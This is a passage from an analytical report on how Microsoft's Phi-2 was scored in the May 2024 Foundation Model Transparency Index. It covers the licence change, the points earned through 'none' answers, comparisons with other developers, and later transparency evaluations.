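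Users had asked for a licence that allowed commercial use. One of them, RonanMcGovern, argued in the thread *Request to make Phi 2 available for Commercial Use* that it would put Microsoft at the forefront of the developer community. A Microsoft employee announced the new licence in that thread and closed the discussion. There is no sign that Microsoft made the change with the index in mind.

The index asks which uses a developer permits or prohibits, how it enforces its usage policy, whether it gives users reasons for enforcement action, and whether they can appeal. Microsoft answered all four questions with "not applicable, mit license" and scored 1 on each. It gave the same answer on enforcing its model behaviour policy (rules about what the model itself may produce), and stated elsewhere that it places no restrictions on the model's behaviour. Microsoft received all eight points on the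 usage and model behaviour policies.

In its answers, Microsoft accurately described the MIT licence and informed the public that anyone may use the downloaded model for any purpose. It could not have given these answers under the first licence, which ruled out commercial use. Readers would then have had reason to ask how Microsoft meant to detect a company that built Phi-2 into a product, and what that company could do if wrongly accused. Microsoft could still have scored by reporting that it did not enforce its terms. Under the MIT licence, it earned full marks on enforcement without disclosing how it enforces restrictions when it has them.

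"Not applicable" is also incomplete for people who use Phi-2 through a hosted service instead of downloading it. The scorers cited Azure's terms of service under another indicator, so they knew that Azure users had further terms to follow. Nvidia's online software catalogue also had a page for the model, last modified on February 27, 2024, which listed Microsoft as the publisher and Microsoft Research as the developer. Anyone who used Phi-2 there agreed to an "acceptable use policy", and questions about enforcement and appeals apply to a service with such a policy.

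### Release, updates and feedback

Microsoft named two distribution channels, Hugging Face and Azure AI Studio, and received the point. The standard requires developers to name every channel they know of, and the Nvidia catalogue appears to be a third. Microsoft also wrote that it had "released in one stage". It did release the weights in one stage, but it first permitted their use only for research and later permitted everyone to use them.

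Microsoft cited only the licence file to explain how it decides whether to release a model. The scorers gave 0 because the file does not describe the process. Microsoft did have an approval process for licence changes. When a user, trian, asked in *Phi-2 license changed to MIT. Plans for Phi-1.5?* whether Phi-1.5 would also get the MIT licence, a Microsoft employee replied that this "involves an internal approval process".

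Microsoft did not disclose who approves a release or on what grounds. This matters more for Phi-2 than for a model kept on Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, and Phi-2 had no safety training, so the decision to release it was Microsoft's last chance to control its risks.

The scorers were much more generous when Microsoft pointed to Hugging Face. For five indicators, Microsoft's whole answer was "Available through hugging face", and it scored 1 on all five. These indicators cover versions, a change log, a policy on withdrawing the model, a way to give feedback, and a summary of feedback. The points for versions and withdrawal are reasonable, because Hugging Face keeps every version of a model's files and users can keep running weights they have downloaded.

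The change log is a weaker case because the standard requires a clear description of each change, but when Microsoft replaced the licence in January 2024, its note read "Upload 3 files".

The feedback summary is weaker still. The scorers decided that the discussion pages on Hugging Face "constitute a form of a feedback summary". These pages hold the feedback itself, so a reader who wanted an overview would have to read the threads one by one. An account of how a developer responded to feedback can also meet the standard, and the thread about the licence contains a request, a response and an outcome, but nobody at Microsoft had summarised any of the threads.

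On the model card, Microsoft advises users to treat the output as a starting point, to check some kinds of generated code by hand, and to evaluate the model before putting it into production. The scorers found no documentation for responsible use there and gave 0. The standard allows for "guidelines for responsible use", which fairly describes that advice. It is difficult to see why the scorers counted a set of discussion threads as a summary but did not count these warnings as guidelines.

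Microsoft answered the questions about user data by citing its general privacy statement and saying that it does not share usage data with outsiders. These answers matter mainly for use through Azure, because Microsoft does not receive what people type into a copy of Phi-2 on their own computers. Microsoft left blank the questions about government inquiries and about which of its products use Phi-2.

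### Impact

Microsoft left all seven impact questions blank. Bommasani and colleagues found that most developers disclose little about downstream impact. Open weights make this impact harder to measure, because a person who has downloaded Phi-2 can run it without further contact with Microsoft.

Download counts are a crude measure of how many people use Phi-2. Hugging Face recorded 911,361 downloads from Microsoft's Phi-2 page in one month of 2026, but automated systems can download the same files repeatedly, and a single download can serve many people. The figure also excludes copies published by others. One of these, published by the user TheBloke, carried the old research licence. On January 6, 2024, eastriver (2024) proposed correcting the label to MIT in *Update LICENSE* but closed the proposal the same day. The old label stayed, and Microsoft could not ensure that people who downloaded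 this copy saw the right terms.

Still, Microsoft could have answered some of the questions in part. Hugging Face lists public applications that use Phi-2, including chatbots, a document question-answering tool and several model rankings. Microsoft could have used such a list to estimate the number of applications and noted that it leaves out private use. The standard requires a "meaningful estimate" of that number, and for market sectors a vague or incomplete summary is enough. Microsoft runs Azure itself, so it could also have reported how many customers had deployed Phi-2 there and in which countries.

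Microsoft could have answered the questions on monitoring and redress without identifying users. It could have stated which channels it monitors. The Nvidia page carried the notice "Your use is logged for security", so at least one channel had some form of monitoring to describe. Microsoft also knew whether it had a redress policy. The number of people affected by Phi-2 is the only one of the seven that it had no realistic way to estimate.

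## Microsoft's score compared with other developers'

Microsoft's 62 points put it fifth of the 14 developers in the May 2024 edition, four points above the average of 58. Bommasani and colleagues gave the developers these totals:

| Rank | Developer | Flagship model | Open weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | Yes | 85 |
| 2= | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 75 |
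| 2= | Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | No | 75 |
| 4 | IBM | Granite | No | 64 |
| 5 | Microsoft | Phi-2 | Yes | 62 |
| 6 | Meta | Llama 2 70B | Yes | 60 |
| 7 | Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | Yes | 58 |
| 8 | Writer | Palmyra-X | No | 56 |
| 9 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes | 55 |
| 10 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | No | 51 |
| 11 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 49 |
| 12 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | No | 47 |
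| 13 | Amazon | Titan Text Express | No | 41 |
| 14 | Adept | Fuyu-8B | Yes | 33 |

The ranking is more informative at the ends than in the middle. Bommasani and colleagues place three developers well above the average, two well below it and the other nine, including Microsoft, near it. Only nine points separate IBM in fourth place from Mistral in ninth. The two scorers initially disagreed often enough that Microsoft could easily have finished ahead of IBM or behind Meta.

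Microsoft scored second-highest among the six developers of open-weight models, far behind the developer of StarCoder, a model for writing code. The median open developer scored 5.5 points higher than the median closed one. But Adept, which released Fuyu-8B's weights, came last.

### Where Microsoft was above and below average

| Area | Microsoft | Average of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **All upstream indicators** | 63% | 46% |
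| Data | 40% | 34% |
| Data labour | 100% | 50% |
| Data access | 0% | 7% |
| Compute | 57% | 51% |
| **All model indicators** | 55% | 61% |
| Capabilities | 100% | 89% |
| Risks | 29% | 47% |
| Model mitigations | 0% | 31% |
| Trustworthiness | 0% | 29% |
| **All downstream indicators** | 69% | 65% |
| Usage policy | 100% | 57% |
| Model behaviour policy | 100% | 69% |
| Impact | 0% | 15% |

Microsoft scored four points above the average developer on the whole index. Most of that lead came from data labour, where Microsoft scored seven points and the average was 3.5. On the model indicators, it scored about two points below average.

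Microsoft received full marks on usage policy, which is unusual for an open developer. Closed developers' median score here was two points higher than open developers', and they generally disclosed more about how they enforce their policies. Microsoft matched the highest-scoring closed developers by answering that the MIT licence leaves nothing to enforce.

Bommasani and colleagues found that developers tend to earn the easier points in a subdomain and miss the harder ones. Microsoft did the reverse on risks. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had properly evaluated unintentional harm and four intentional harm. Microsoft was one of the five, yet it missed the point for describing risks. Adept was the only other developer to miss that point, and Microsoft and Adept were also the only two to miss the point for documentation on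 responsible use. Both of Microsoft's zeros came from strict readings of its model card, so they probably exaggerate how much it differs from the other developers.

Some of Microsoft's other zeros don't set it apart from most developers. No developer scored on four of the seven impact indicators: market sectors, people affected, usage reports and geography. Only StarCoder's developers scored on data creators, copyright status, licence status and personal information. Those eight indicators make up about a fifth of Microsoft's 38 zeros. By contrast, other developers earned points on model mitigations, where Microsoft earned none.

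### The points from "none" answers

In Stanford CRFM's published report, Microsoft earned 17 of its 62 points with "none" answers, meaning that something did not exist, did not apply, or was something Microsoft did not do.

| Matter | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Data labour | 6 | No human labour |
| Usage policy | 4 | No restrictions under the MIT licence |
| Model behaviour policy | 3 | No restrictions on the model's behaviour |
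| Third parties | 1 | None involved |
| Additional dependencies | 1 | None |
| Detection of generated text | 1 | No mechanism |
| Sharing of usage data | 1 | Microsoft does not share it |

The count depends slightly on the rule used. It includes the point for permitted model behaviour, where Microsoft cited its list of intended uses and the scorers supplied the justification, which was that Microsoft imposes no restrictions. It excludes the point for the release process, which Microsoft called "not applicable" but described as a release in one stage.

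Sixteen of the 17 were new disclosures. The only other new disclosures were Microsoft's account of how it selected data sources and its range for training compute. The first is hard to reconcile with the web text in Phi-2's training data, and the second is probably too low. So Microsoft disclosed almost no new positive facts about Phi-2 in response to the questionnaire. Other developers disclosed more. AI21 Labs and Writer, for example, reported their carbon emissions for the first time.

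New disclosures also explain why Microsoft finished above average. They added 18 points to Microsoft's score and 14.2 to the average developer's. Without them, both would have scored about 44.

There is a good case for giving points to these answers. A teacher who suspects that a student used Phi-2 learns from the report that Microsoft has no tool for detecting the model's text, and a researcher who wants data on how people use the model learns that Microsoft does not share any. Neither would know this if Microsoft had not answered. Refusing the points would also penalise developers for lacking practices they may have no reason to adopt. For example, a company that employs no data workers cannot publish their wages.

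The index often counts a single fact several times. Once Microsoft had said that no human labour was involved, its answers on employer, location, wages, instructions and protections added nothing. Its answers on enforcement, justification and appeals likewise add nothing for a reader who knows that the licence doesn't restrict use. Counting the labour, usage policy and behaviour policy answers once each would leave Microsoft with 52 points out of 90, or 58%. Removing all 17 indicators would leave 45 out of 83, or 54%. Neither figure can be compared with the published average, because other developers also earned points this way. For instance, OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it could not detect text from GPT-4.

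For six of the 17 points, the scorers accepted a "none" answer that their written standard does not provide for. "None" or "no restrictions" is still a natural answer to the questions about the use of human labour and the permitted uses of the model. That is harder to argue for the other four points, which cover the employer, location and instructions of data workers, and appeals. The standard awards the appeals point to a developer that "provides" an appeals mechanism, and Microsoft provides none for Phi-2.

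The labour points were harder to earn for developers that did employ data workers. Several described their instructions in general terms or said they paid more than the local minimum wage, and earned no point for it. Among developers that disclosed using outside data workers, only Stability AI stated what it paid. The labour scores are therefore a poor measure of candour, because Microsoft's one sentence scored higher than answers that contained more information.

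Microsoft could have earned five more points with "none" answers, which would have raised its score to 67 and put it ahead of IBM. A developer can meet the standards for describing mitigations, demonstrating mitigations, monitoring, redress and responsible-use documentation by saying that it has none. For responsible-use documentation, it may say that it offers the model "as is", a phrase in the MIT licence. "None" is also acceptable for data curation and filtering harmful content, but Microsoft could not have given that answer truthfully because it curated its data and says it selected websites partly for safety.

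Bommasani and colleagues noticed the same thing among open developers in general, who often miss points on mitigations because they do not state that they applied none. Such a statement about Phi-2 would have been more useful to the public than most of the 17 answers that scored. For someone deciding whether to build a product on Phi-2, it is more useful to know that the model has no safety training than that there is no way to appeal a ban, since Microsoft cannot ban users anyway.

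### What the index authors concluded

Bommasani and colleagues say little about Microsoft by name. Their most important remark concerns data labour, where the average score rose from 17% in October 2023 to 50%. They attribute much of the rise to Microsoft, Mistral and the StarCoder group, which used no data labour outside their own organisations. The other 11 developers averaged 36%. These percentages imply that the three developers earned 21 of the 49 labour points awarded, which supports the objection that "none" answers can make a field look more open than it is.

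The May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index also compares two industry groups. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose stated aims include advancing safety research. The AI Alliance, which includes IBM, Meta and Hugging Face, often argues for open weights. The median score of the Alliance's members was 12 points higher than that of the Forum's founders. Microsoft was the exception among the founders, scoring 11 points more than Anthropic, the next highest.

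The six developers new to the index, including Microsoft, averaged 57.5, about a point less than the eight that had been through it before. Bommasani and colleagues were looking for an effect seen in audits of face recognition systems. In 2017, researchers showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three had reduced the disparities considerably, while two companies new to the audit still had large ones. The index showed little sign of a similar effect, possibly because the newcomers could read the 100 indicators and the first edition's results before they answered.

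Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) identifies three areas where the industry as a whole has made no real progress: copyright, licences and personal information in training data; the effectiveness of mitigations; and downstream impact. Microsoft scored 0 on every indicator that directly covers these areas.

Companies gave Bommasani and colleagues several reasons for withholding information, including legal exposure, trade secrets and the work of getting approval from lawyers, engineers and executives. Some did not have the information because a cloud provider or a customer held it. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute these reasons to Microsoft, which gave no reasons in the entries it left blank. Aleph Alpha, by contrast, said it could not share its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

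The May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index acknowledges two limitations that bear directly on the 17 points. It sets a low bar for awarding points, which it may raise in future by rounding half-points down, and it has no "not applicable" option. Microsoft wrote "not applicable" in seven answers and scored on six of them. With such an option, the index could have left these indicators out of the total instead of giving Microsoft either a barely earned point or an undeserved zero.

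### Phi-2 as a flagship model

Phi-2 is a poor fit for the criterion on resources, one of the Index's three criteria for a flagship model. Its training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Writer reported 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship, about 40 times as much, and AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³, about 30 times as much.

The evidence on capabilities is mixed. Microsoft Research compared Phi-2 favourably with Meta's flagship, Llama 2 70B. It also said Phi-2 matched or outperformed Google's Gemini Nano 2 "despite being smaller in size", but Google's flagship in the index was the much more capable Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Microsoft disclosed nothing about Phi-2's impact.

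Microsoft still had a reasonable argument for submitting Phi-2. Many of its AI products ran on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI submitted GPT-4 itself. Phi-2 was recent, Microsoft had built it, and the company's chief executive had announced it in person. Microsoft does not explain the choice in its published answers.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might choose its most transparent model to raise its score, but they do not suggest that Microsoft did this.

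It is also unclear whether choosing Phi-2 raised or lowered Microsoft's score compared with choosing a larger model behind a paid service. Microsoft could answer "none" to many questions because Phi-2 is a small model with no fine-tuning and a permissive licence, and its open weights settle most questions about access and architecture. The same features made it harder for Microsoft to score on mitigations and impact. Closed developers did better on risks and mitigations.

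The choice of Phi-2 limits what can be concluded from Microsoft's score. CIO Dive reported the results as a contest among "industry heavyweights", listing Phi-2 alongside GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Microsoft's 62 and OpenAI's 49 show that Microsoft disclosed more about Phi-2 than OpenAI did about GPT-4, but not that Microsoft would have been as open about a model of GPT-4's size and commercial value.

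### After May 2024

Microsoft declined to take part in the next edition, which came out in December 2025. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports, half as many as in 2024. They do not name the companies that gave reasons for declining. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies with business customers, and a third said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues also compiled reports from public information on six other developers, chosen for their importance to the field, but not on Microsoft.

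The average score fell to 40.69. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. These falls partly reflect changes to the index, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report.

Several of the changes would have affected Phi-2's score. Wan and colleagues wrote that earlier editions sometimes gave points for disclosures "that were not useful", such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". Phi-2 earned its point for "reasoning and language understanding", which is not much more specific. Under the new standard, developers must disclose the capabilities they optimised for after the initial training. They must also publish code and prompts before their evaluations count as reproducible. The 2024 scorers presumed that standard tests were reproducible.

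The new edition also has fewer indicators on which a developer can repeat the same "none" answer. A single indicator now covers the pay, location and protections of data workers. The new edition drops the questions on justifying enforcement and on appeals, and developers must instead give enforcement statistics and any regional differences in policy. New indicators cover where synthetic data came from, why the developer generated it, and which other models the flagship model derives from. These are much more relevant to Phi-2 than the old labour questions, and Microsoft had already published part of the answer by naming GPT-3.5 as a source.

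AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026) is an outside evaluation of one of the training-data summaries that Microsoft published under the EU's AI Act. The summary covers Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024. The evaluators rated qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness, and combined the ratings into scores for transparency and usefulness. On March 31, 2026, they gave the summary itself 87 out of 100 for transparency and 82 for usefulness.

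Some of the contents scored lower. In January, AIAL had given the general information section 71 for transparency, including 50 for clarity and 54 for correctness. That section covers the size of the training data, for which Microsoft (2025) gave the same very wide range as in its summary for Phi-2.

These ratings do not show that Microsoft became more open about data after Phi-2 earned four points out of ten. AIAL rated how well Microsoft had completed a legally required summary for a different model, and it used a graded scale. The 2024 index required the size of the data to one significant figure, so a range whose upper end is 10,000 times its lower end would not have qualified.
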